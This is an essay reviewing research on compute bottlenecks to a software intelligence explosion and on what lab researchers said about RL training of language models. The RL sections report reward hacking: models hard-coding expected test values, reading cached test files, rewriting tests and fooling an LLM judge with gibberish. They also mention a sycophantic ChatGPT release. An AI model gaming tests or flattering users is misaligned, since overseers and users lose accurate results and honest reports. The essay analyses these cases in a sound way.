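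Later evidence contradicts some of the magazine's other assumptions. It guessed that labs used about 60% of their compute to serve customers and 10% for experiments, though it called these numbers extremely rough. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and development as on serving users in 2024. The magazine also assumed that labs ran no copies, but Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, which may have been tiny, but it evidently thought the AI labour was worth giving up some experiments.

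Another reader noticed the gap in the reasoning. The magazine kept quoting Douglas on ten times more compute, so the reader politely asked whether some number would change the author's mind if the sentence had been about ten times more "intellectual labor at my level". The case against rapid automation depends on the answer, which Patel hadn't asked for.

The author wondered what the extra researchers would do. If they ran experiments, each would get a tenth of the compute, and the author suspected that concentrating compute behind a few very good people pays off. But a lab with ten times more people thinking of ideas could pick only the best ones and check experiments for bugs before running them. The author expected some benefit that would eventually tail off, but found it unclear what this would look like and wished someone would survey lab researchers about it.

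The reply also included the good point that AI researchers use compute, so a lab can't multiply its labour and keep the same chips for experiments. Suppose that AI workers supply ten times the labour but occupy half the chips. With σ at 0.83, research is about 8% slower than before. Under Cobb-Douglas it is 1.2 times faster, and with σ at 2.58 it is 3.7 times faster. The author's scepticism is therefore right if σ is 0.83 and badly wrong if it is 2.58, and we can't tell from Douglas's remark which case applies.

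### Is there a ceiling?

Three months later, the research nonprofit Forethought published *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips. The paper treats a shortage of compute as the best objection to this scenario, but argues that the objection is weaker than it looks.

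Epoch AI had quantified the objection using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 (ρ of about −0.4), taken from Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing. Forethought calculated that with that value, and with compute and labour weighted equally (α = 0.5), unlimited labour would make AI software improve at most about six times faster, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

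Forethought used equal weights throughout and considered α the less important parameter. It is less important for whether a ceiling exists, but it strongly affects how high the ceiling is. The middle column below uses Forethought's equal weights, and the last column uses the weight that fits Douglas's guess.

| ρ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with Douglas's guess |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.1 |
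| −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.3 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 7.8 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 26 |

If compute already matters as much as Douglas thought, adding labour helps less, whatever the value of ρ. This is true well below the ceiling too. With equal weights, a thousand times more labour speeds research up between 10 times (at ρ = −0.2) and 32 times (under Cobb-Douglas). With the weights implied by Douglas's guess, the range is about 3 to 8 times.

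Forethought gave several reasons to expect ρ to be higher in AI research than in factories. Most economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Those estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI systems might do that in days. Some routes to better AI may also need few large experiments, and a lab only needs one of them to work.

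Forethought also argued that the ceilings are implausibly low. After talking to researchers about what they could do with abundant labour (better experimental designs, smaller tests, stopping bad runs early, optimising all the code), it judged a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is an intuition, and Forethought admitted that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. If the intuition and Douglas's number are both right, ρ must be slightly above −0.1, which is close to Cobb-Douglas.

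Forethought's own best guess was a ρ between −0.2 and 0. It estimated a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. An explosion here means that effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

The history of the field also counts against a very low ρ. Compute has grown much faster than staff, and if the two are strong complements, the more plentiful input matters less and less. Suppose that compute per researcher has grown a thousandfold (an illustrative figure) and that compute's elasticity is now 0.7. With ρ at −0.4, labour's elasticity would have been below 0.03 at the start, so hiring more researchers would have added almost nothing in the early days of deep learning. That is hard to believe, because a few people's ideas changed the field in that period.

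### Asking more than one researcher

Forethought also had survey evidence that Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had collected for their work on AI forecasts. They had asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times.

This concerns labour, but it's about quality, which Douglas's remark doesn't cover. The two guesses are also hard to reconcile. With ρ at −0.2 and Douglas's weight, even unlimited labour makes research only 4.3 times faster, which is less than the sixfold speedup the researchers expected from better colleagues alone. The comparison is loose because real labs already employ some of those top people, so their gain would be less than sixfold. Still, it's some evidence that ρ is higher, or that a formula with one kind of labour leaves out something important.

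Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that counting all labour in the same units has an absurd consequence. If enough weak researchers could always match a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagined AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster. They estimated that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They drew on several surveys of researchers, a list of specific things that AI researchers could improve, and a simple Cobb-Douglas model.

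If a faster thinker counts the same as several slower ones, Douglas's remark amounts to 900 times more labour (30 × 30) and can be run through the same scenario. Under Cobb-Douglas, that makes research 7.8 times faster, close to the median of 8. With σ at 0.83 research is 2.9 times faster, and with σ at 2.58 it's about 260 times faster. The match with Douglas's number depends on the elasticity of substitution being exactly 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume in their main model and call an important assumption.

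### What lab spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) from what labs bought. Over the past decade, researchers' pay rose while the price of compute fell. If a lab can easily replace people with compute, it should respond by buying a lot more compute per person. When pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab would buy about six times as much compute per person if σ is 2.58, twice as much if σ is 1, and the same amount if σ is zero.

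Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 firm-years (one firm in one year), give an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This estimate implies that the two are strong substitutes.

They then assumed that only experiments close to full size are informative. Under that assumption, useful experiments have become more expensive even though computation has become cheaper, because frontier models keep getting bigger. When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could afford, they got an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero people and experiments are perfect complements. Combined with Douglas's guess, an elasticity of zero means that ten times more researchers with the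 same chips would not speed up research at all.

So the same data support both a labour effect of 4.2 times and no labour effect. In Whitfill and Wu's economic model, a software intelligence explosion is at least plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in the algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

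The choice between the two versions depends on how far small experiments can be trusted, which Douglas did discuss with Patel. His warning that changes can help at small scale and hurt at large scale favours the second version. Forethought argued against that version by pointing out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is a good argument against an extreme bottleneck, but it is weaker when applied to a single lab, since the biggest labs' budgets have grown enormously too.

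The data are also much weaker than the standard error suggests. The headcounts come from PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. For several firms and years, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate pay from job adverts and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

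Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs, which suggests the ratio of research to training compute was far off. That error wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, since a constant drops out of the calculation. But a constant ratio also means a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is supposed to study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

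The first estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute. The paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on how much extra labour can increase speed. Using Douglas's guess, an estimate of 0.89 would mean that ten times more labour multiplies speed by about 1.8, and that no amount of labour could multiply it by more than about 14.

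### The question Patel didn't ask

Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, and the 2026 paper describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring how much research effort rises with the capability of AI models, without working out how labour and compute combine. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's score built from many benchmarks. By their rough calibration, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

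They then spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point, below the threshold. They consider the engineers' figure very likely too high. However, they think the return is rising, and a compute bottleneck would make it fall, so the measurement has to be repeated as models improve.

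Tadepalli made the most recent attempt, in October 2026. The baseline elasticity of substitution is 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the economy, with a range from 0 to 0.83. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about the elasticity accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The dispute about bottlenecks still matters, though, because compute in Tadepalli's model means the chips that run AI researchers. The paper explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which is the kind Douglas was talking about.

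Cunningham and colleagues also suggest ways to measure the missing number. The best would be an experiment in which a lab randomly varies how much staff and compute its teams get, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. This is nearly the survey that Inference Magazine's author wished for twenty months earlier. The managers' answers about doubling both would also test the assumption of constant returns.

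Doubling may be too small a change to ask about, though. If Douglas's guess is right, twice the researchers would make research 1.18 times faster with σ at 0.83, 1.23 times faster under Cobb-Douglas, and 1.42 times faster with σ at 2.58. A manager might be able to rule out the last, but nobody can tell an 18% gain from a 23% gain by intuition, even though the speedup from adding researchers has a ceiling in the first case and not in the second. Asking about ten times more researchers would separate the answers better, since research would be 1.6, 2.0 or 4.2 times faster, but managers would have to imagine a lab that none of them has worked in.

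## What did researchers say about reinforcement learning that papers had not?

When Douglas guessed in March 2024 what ten times more compute would do for Gemini, the biggest training runs were still pre-training runs. He returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast fourteen months later and said the biggest change since then was that RL in language models had "finally worked". By then the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published its training method and academics were running RL on open models, so outsiders can check much of what researchers said about RL. Some of what they said had already been published.

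### How o1 came to backtrack

OpenAI had already published the main results when Brown, Lightman and Akkaya spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2024. The graphs in its launch post for o1 showed scores rising both with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI also wrote in the post that the model learned to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when it was stuck.

In the interview, the researchers explained how this had happened. The team wanted a model that could notice a mistake and go back, and they often discussed how to enable that. Brown said they eventually felt they should at least try letting the model think for longer as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared "almost emergently". Lightman had doubted he would ever see it, because a language model only adds the next token. He changed his mind when he read outputs in which the model wrote that it had gone wrong and should take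 a step back.

DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in January 2025, provides an independent test of this account. The researchers gave a pre-trained model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a set format. They showed it no examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for strong American high school students. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to re-examine its own steps.

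Brown was right that nobody has to design backtracking. But Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek's pre-trained model already backtracked occasionally before RL. RL made an existing behaviour common, so calling it "emergent" is a bit strong.

DeepSeek was also more open about failure than the o1 team. Brown said that a lot of OpenAI's earlier research on reasoning hadn't worked out, but he didn't say which. DeepSeek named two methods that had failed for it: a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and rewards for individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek also let users read R1's full reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's, partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared this to keeping a model's weights private.

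### Why the reward has to be clean

Douglas told Patel that people judge answers badly, so RL from human ratings brings a model's outputs closer to what people want without necessarily making it better at anything difficult. Automatic checks are much closer to the truth than human ratings are.

Feedback from users has the same weakness. Douglas said a thumbs-up can be a "pretty terrible" reward signal, and mentioned the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had recently withdrawn because it flattered people. When Claude writes code for him that is 90% right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he wants. Training that counted this as a rejection would penalize code that was mostly right.

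The problem gets worse the longer a lab trains a model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI had shown this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained models to score well with an imperfect imitation of a judge, and the true quality of the answers first rose and then fell as the models exploited the imitation's errors. A cleaner reward lets a lab use far more compute before quality starts to fall. So Douglas's point wasn't new, though he explained it well.

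He used it to explain why models had improved faster at software engineering than at most other things. You can test code by running it, but there is no such test for a great essay. He thought AI would help someone win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that can be verified. He said machine learning research is especially easy to verify because the researcher can just check whether the loss went down.

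Even with clean rewards, a model can reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Suppose a test calls a function with the input 7 and expects 49. A function that squares its input passes, and so does one that always returns 49. Both earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever one the model writes. Douglas said models look for the test in cached Python files and hard-code the expected values if they can work out what the test is doing.

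Anthropic had already disclosed the basic problem in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reported that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly or changed the tests to match its code. The cached files were a more concrete detail than most published accounts offered. Douglas expected the tasks to become much longer and broader over the next year or two, and gave "make money on the internet" as an example. He thought its clear objective made it a good RL task in some ways, but he also saw "incredible scope for misalignment".

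### Why the learning curve doesn't start flat

Douglas said that in RL papers from around 2017, learning curves stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basic mechanics of its world, then rose steeply. Language models skip this flat period because pre-training has already taught them to do some of the tasks.

In GRPO, the RL method that DeepSeek published, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, say 16, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each pass scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. (Most versions then rescale these numbers.) Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

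If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. At a success rate of 5%, 56% of groups will. R1-Zero started above 15% on AIME problems, so it had correct answers to learn from immediately.

Douglas thought that much of the early jump in scores from reinforcement learning comes from the model learning to use abilities it already has. He was commenting on the claim that a model can learn from a single example. That claim came from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), in which Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small model on one maths problem and raised its score on a standard maths test from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem can't contain that much mathematics. Douglas thought it teaches the model to backtrack and to format its answer properly, and that the learning after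 that is "probably" of the normal kind, though he offered no evidence for this claim about later learning.

### Why labs waited to spend more

Patel wondered why labs spent so little on RL if it worked so well. Amodei had written in January 2025 that every company was still spending only a small amount on RL, and that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Patel contrasted this with the hundreds of millions spent on pre-training.

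Douglas compared the timing of a big RL run to that of a space mission, in which a ship that leaves later, with better technology, overtakes one that left earlier. A lab wants to be sure that it has the right algorithm before it pays for a big run. With RL, a lab can also add abilities to a finished model gradually, release the result and then spend more, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. In pre-training, by contrast, a mistake discovered halfway through can ruin the whole run.

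The low spending was already public, but this explanation for it was new, at least from someone scaling up RL at a lab. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic had spent, but DeepSeek's spending is better known. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for its pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in an earlier paper, that would cost $200,000.

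Douglas said this was also why DeepSeek had come so close to o1. When every lab uses little compute on a new stage of training, a lab with fewer chips can use as much as the leader.

### Paying people or paying for compute

Labs also have to decide how much help to give the model within each task. Patel asked whether they would need to build a special training environment for every skill, which he thought could take a decade. Douglas called this a question of efficiency. Feedback on every token would be ideal, but experts would have to produce it, and their time is expensive. Labs could instead reward only the final result and pay for enough attempts for the model to succeed, which he compared to letting a monkey keep hitting the typewriter.

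Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task in about one attempt out of 1,024. If each step has its own check and the model can retry the step until it passes, it needs about two tries per step, or twenty in total. But if pre-training has already raised the success rate to 90% per step, the model completes the whole task in about 35% of attempts, and paying someone to write the intermediate checks would hardly be worth it. This is why Douglas said the right balance depends on how strong the model's prior is, meaning how likely it already is to do sensible things.

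He argued that labs were spending more on compute than on people, because Nvidia's revenue was much higher than that of Scale AI, which sold human-made training data. Otherwise, he said, Scale's revenue would have been something like $10 billion. The comparison is crude, because most of Nvidia's chips have nothing to do with RL and labs had other suppliers of data.

OpenAI had published work on the more expensive option, grading each step, two years earlier. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to maths problems as right or wrong. A model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. DeepSeek later tried rewarding steps without success and gave up, partly because a step is hard to define and harder to grade automatically.

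### Does RL teach anything new?

Patel also raised a paper from Tsinghua University. Yang Yue and colleagues had asked in April 2025 whether RL gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. They measured Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

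1 − (1 − p)^N

With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With hundreds, the models they had started from caught up and often solved more problems.

RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

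Douglas replied that the Tsinghua team had used Llama and Qwen models, and he doubted that the RL had used nearly as much compute as pre-training. He considered compute a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a stage of training adds. DeepMind's Go and chess programs had learned to play better than any human from RL alone, so he saw nothing in the method itself that prevents it from adding new knowledge.

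Douglas was right about the models, and R1-Zero fits his proxy quite well. A stage that used under 4% as much compute as pre-training could hardly have taught the model most of the mathematics it needed to go from 15.6% to 71.0%. The board games are a weaker argument, because a language model gets no signal from a problem it never solves. In Go, as Douglas pointed out later in the conversation, one player always wins, so the program always gets a signal.

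Bricken objected to the measure because even monkeys with typewriters eventually write Shakespeare. He said that what matters for real tasks is getting the model to zero in on reasonable actions. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it can produce any answer. Whether an ability was "already there" therefore depends on how many attempts you count.

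Another problem with counting attempts is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues made a similar objection in June 2025. They counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct, and found that RL did extend what models could solve. But guessing can't explain all of the Tsinghua team's results, because the team had checked some of the reasoning by hand and also tested on code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

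Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia came closer to testing Douglas's objection in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks and reported that it solved problems the original model failed, no matter how many attempts that model was given. The largest gains came on tasks where the original model had performed worst.

In the latest work, the answer depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems and compared them with the originals at up to 1,024 attempts. As in the Tsinghua work, the trained models most commonly did better than the originals with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt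 and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of competitive programming problems.

They also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions. After RL, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a much faster binary search.

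This doesn't show that RL invented the strategy. If the original model used binary search in 5% of its attempts, 16 samples would miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that RL invented it. In their mathematical model, RL only changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. That alone can raise or lower the number of problems it solves in 1,024 attempts, depending on whether training happened to favour or suppress rare strategies that the problems need.

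So the Tsinghua result is real and common, but it isn't a general law about RL. Douglas's objection about compute remains open, because Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps. Testing it at frontier scale would require comparing a lab's best reasoning model with the pre-trained model it was built from, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release those pre-trained models.

### When there is no answer key

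Two months after the May interview, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. A program can compare a final number with the right one, but it can't easily grade an ordinary written proof. Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Brown discussed the result with Sequoia Capital. Metacast's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* (2025) describes the episode as covering general-purpose RL on "hard-to-verify tasks". The claim that RL could work on such tasks was new and important because the usual method needs an automatic check. OpenAI had not published its method, so nobody could test whether it was as general as the team suggested.

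Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that "reinforcement learning is terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. Karpathy had helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, but he wasn't working at a lab at the time of the interview.

Karpathy's main complaint was about how RL assigns credit. A model might make a hundred attempts at a maths problem and reach the right answer in three. RL then strengthens every token in those three, including any wrong turns. A minute of work produces one piece of feedback, which RL applies to the whole attempt. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would consider which parts of their work had gone well.

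A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only if the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model passes 1% of the time, the result carries an average of 0.08 bits, for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Bricken had made much the same point in May when he said that RL loses a lot of the training signal. RL has always had this weakness, so the point was not new.

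Rewarding or penalizing every step of an attempt according to its final result makes RL wasteful, but doesn't stop it from working. If a pointless detour turns up equally often in passing and failing attempts, it is rewarded in the passing ones and penalized in the failing ones, so the effects roughly cancel out over many attempts. This requires more compute. Douglas and Karpathy broadly agree about the mechanism. Douglas thought enough compute and the right algorithm would get around the problem, while Karpathy expected the field to need three, four or five more big changes in its algorithms.

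The obvious fix is to grade each step of a solution. Nobody can write a program for that, so labs use another language model as the judge. Karpathy said that models almost always find a way to fool the judge if training runs long enough. It might work for ten or twenty training steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand. He described a run in which the reward suddenly became perfect, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. The researchers found that the answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this had appeared in the judge's training data, and it gave the answers full marks. Adding such answers to that data helps, he said, but the new judge will have other weaknesses.

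Karpathy thought this story was probably public, though he wasn't sure, and he didn't say where it had happened. The general danger was already known, and DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models in R1-Zero because of it. But a month after the interview, DeepSeek published a counterexample to the stronger claim, DeepSeekMath-V2, which showed that a language model can be a good enough judge, at least in maths and with a lot of extra work. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used a further check to catch criticisms that the grader had made up. It then used those grades to reward a proof-writing model, and reported gold-medal performance on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

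Despite his complaint, Karpathy didn't dismiss the results. Willison (2026) quotes an April 2026 passage, filed under Karpathy's name, that credits the dramatic progress in coding partly to rewards that can be checked, such as whether unit tests pass.

### A scaling law for RL

In the same month as Karpathy's interview, Khatri and colleagues published what they described as the first large systematic study of how RL scales. They did most of the work at Meta and used over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back. Then they fitted a curve to the results:

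R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The curve looks like a stretched S on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis.

This lets them distinguish changes that reach the same ceiling with less compute from changes that raise the ceiling. Most of the popular tricks, including the order in which the model sees problems and a penalty for long answers, turned out to save compute without raising the ceiling. The largest effect they report on the ceiling came from reducing a numerical mismatch. The chips that generate attempts run different software from those that update the model, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is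 very sensitive to this difference. MiniMax had found that using more precise numbers in the last layer reduces the mismatch. With this fix, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

That is a better argument for waiting than Douglas's. In his analogy, the spaceship that leaves early still arrives, but later. A lab that had spent a fortune on RL without the fix would never have got above 0.52, according to these curves. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot, which Douglas had said about pre-training in 2024.

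They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is useful, but it extrapolates compute by only a factor of two, or almost three for a larger model. The GPT-4 report describes a much harder test, in which OpenAI extrapolated from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

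*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, reports that the larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This supports what Bricken told Patel in May, that larger models learn from fewer examples, and gives labs another reason to keep investing in pre-training.

### What Nair and Tay added

Ashvin Nair worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before moving to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In a December 2025 interview for Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he said that people at OpenAI had long been convinced that RL was the way to much better intelligence, and that it began to work once pre-training was good enough. He said they saw human feedback as a side branch because it can't use much compute. The interview's machine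 transcript garbles some names.

The early evidence came from an experiment on quite a small model, which reasoned with unusual accuracy and reached maths scores that would otherwise have required a lot more pre-training. Nair said the first models weren't much better than existing ones, so it took some conviction to scale them up. Progress felt smooth inside OpenAI, with each run a little better than the last, while outsiders saw sudden leaps. None of this had been in OpenAI's papers, and it can't be checked without internal records, but it fits what Brown and Lightman had said.

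Nair also said that the big labs had converged on a similar form of RL, citing a graph of Anthropic's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, that looked just like OpenAI's. But different methods can produce similar curves, and he hadn't worked at Anthropic, so his view of OpenAI's own method is much more reliable than his view of its competitors'.

Nair said he had spent about a year studying how RL's training settings affect each other and how they should change with scale. He wrote little code. He ran experiments and looked at graphs, which he said were "just sitting in my head". An AI system would need all of them to do his job. People take this kind of tacit knowledge with them when they change employers, as Nair had just done. Khatri and colleagues had published work on a small part of the same subject two months earlier.

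Yi Tay of Google DeepMind, who helped lead the training of the Gemini model that also reached gold standard at the 2025 Olympiad, spoke to Latent Space in January 2026. The programme's notes, *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, report that the team trained that version in about a week and dropped AlphaProof, Google's system for writing proofs that a computer can verify, to rely on Gemini alone. They wondered whether they could get to AGI if one model couldn't do it.

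Tay preferred on-policy RL, in which a model learns from its own attempts, to off-policy learning, in which it imitates someone else's. He compared on-policy RL to people learning from their mistakes. In practice, labs don't keep strictly to on-policy RL, because waiting for every attempt to finish before updating the model leaves chips idle. They let the chips that generate attempts run a slightly outdated copy of the model instead. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when that copy could be up to eight updates old.

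According to the notes, Tay also thought the closed labs' lead over open research was growing, because their secret tricks build on each other. But DeepSeek had matched o1 within months of its release, which suggests that those tricks gave the labs little advantage, at least in early 2025.

### Does RL scale like pre-training?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the broadest claim about RL in February 2026, when the company was raising and spending billions on the assumption that scaling continues. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel remarked that RL, unlike pre-training, had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that other companies had published results in which scores on maths contests were log-linear in training time, meaning that each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw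 this too, on a wide variety of tasks: "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training."

The maths results were already public, but the results on a wider variety of tasks were new, and Anthropic published no curves for them. Patel wasn't quite right either, because Khatri and colleagues had published a scaling law four months earlier, though not for a frontier lab's best model.

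At first sight their S-shaped curve contradicts Amodei, because it flattens out. But the middle of an S is nearly straight. With B set to 1, it looks like this:

| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 41 points |
| 10 | 91% | 41 points |
| 100 | 99% | 8 points |

A lab that had gone from the first row to the third would see two equal gains and could honestly call the trend log-linear, but the next tenfold increase would add little. Cheng and colleagues derived both curves as local approximations of the same process. They found that the training data and the test affect how well a fitted curve predicts later training.

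The flattening needn't stop a lab from making progress, though. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one model and one set of problems, so a lab that nears the ceiling can start a new curve with harder problems or a better pre-trained model. Pre-training curves flatten too, towards the constant c in the GPT-4 report's formula. Whether more RL compute keeps improving models then depends on the supply of good tasks and on whether skills learned on some tasks carry over to others. In November 2025, Sutskever said that companies were by then using more compute for RL than for pre-training, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that he based this on what people say on Twitter.

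Nair and Amodei disagree about how well RL generalises beyond the tasks a model trains on. Nair said that RL can make a model the best in the world at those tasks but doesn't generalise much beyond them, so labs have to bring economically useful work into training. He joined Cursor partly because its product already contains much of that work. Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He compared RL's current stage to the step from GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on a narrow collection of fiction, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. In his account, labs train on many tasks so that models start to generalise in this way, and they don't need to cover every skill.

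The experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem to fit Nair's description better. RL on maths reliably improved performance on maths. On many other tasks, it made one of the Qwen and Gemma models better and the other worse, although both had trained on the same problems. But this was narrow training on small models, which should generalise badly if Amodei's comparison is right. The curves that could support him are Anthropic's, which cover many kinds of task at once, including some that the model had never trained on.

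## Do measurements support what researchers say about AI speeding up their work?

Lab researchers use the coding models they train, and what they say about them has changed a lot in two years. In March 2024, Bricken told Patel that Claude could write only small modules for him in Anthropic's codebase. He wanted models that were more reliable and could read far more of the code at once, and he thought it plausible that they would automate most of his tasks within a few years. Faster engineering would let him run more experiments, and he expected such gains to compound, though he did not predict an intelligence explosion.

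Douglas imagined an assistant that would help him code "multiple times faster". He also said there were no great tests of this, and that people should be trying very hard to measure how much of a software engineer's job AI could do.

When Bricken and Douglas returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Bricken said a model could already save him a whole day on some tasks, such as boilerplate website code. Douglas said models handled difficult problems well if the problem was narrow and gave clear feedback, but struggled with changes across many files and with vague tasks that needed exploration. Karpathy described a similar limit that October, saying coding agents kept misreading a small training codebase he had written in an unusual style.

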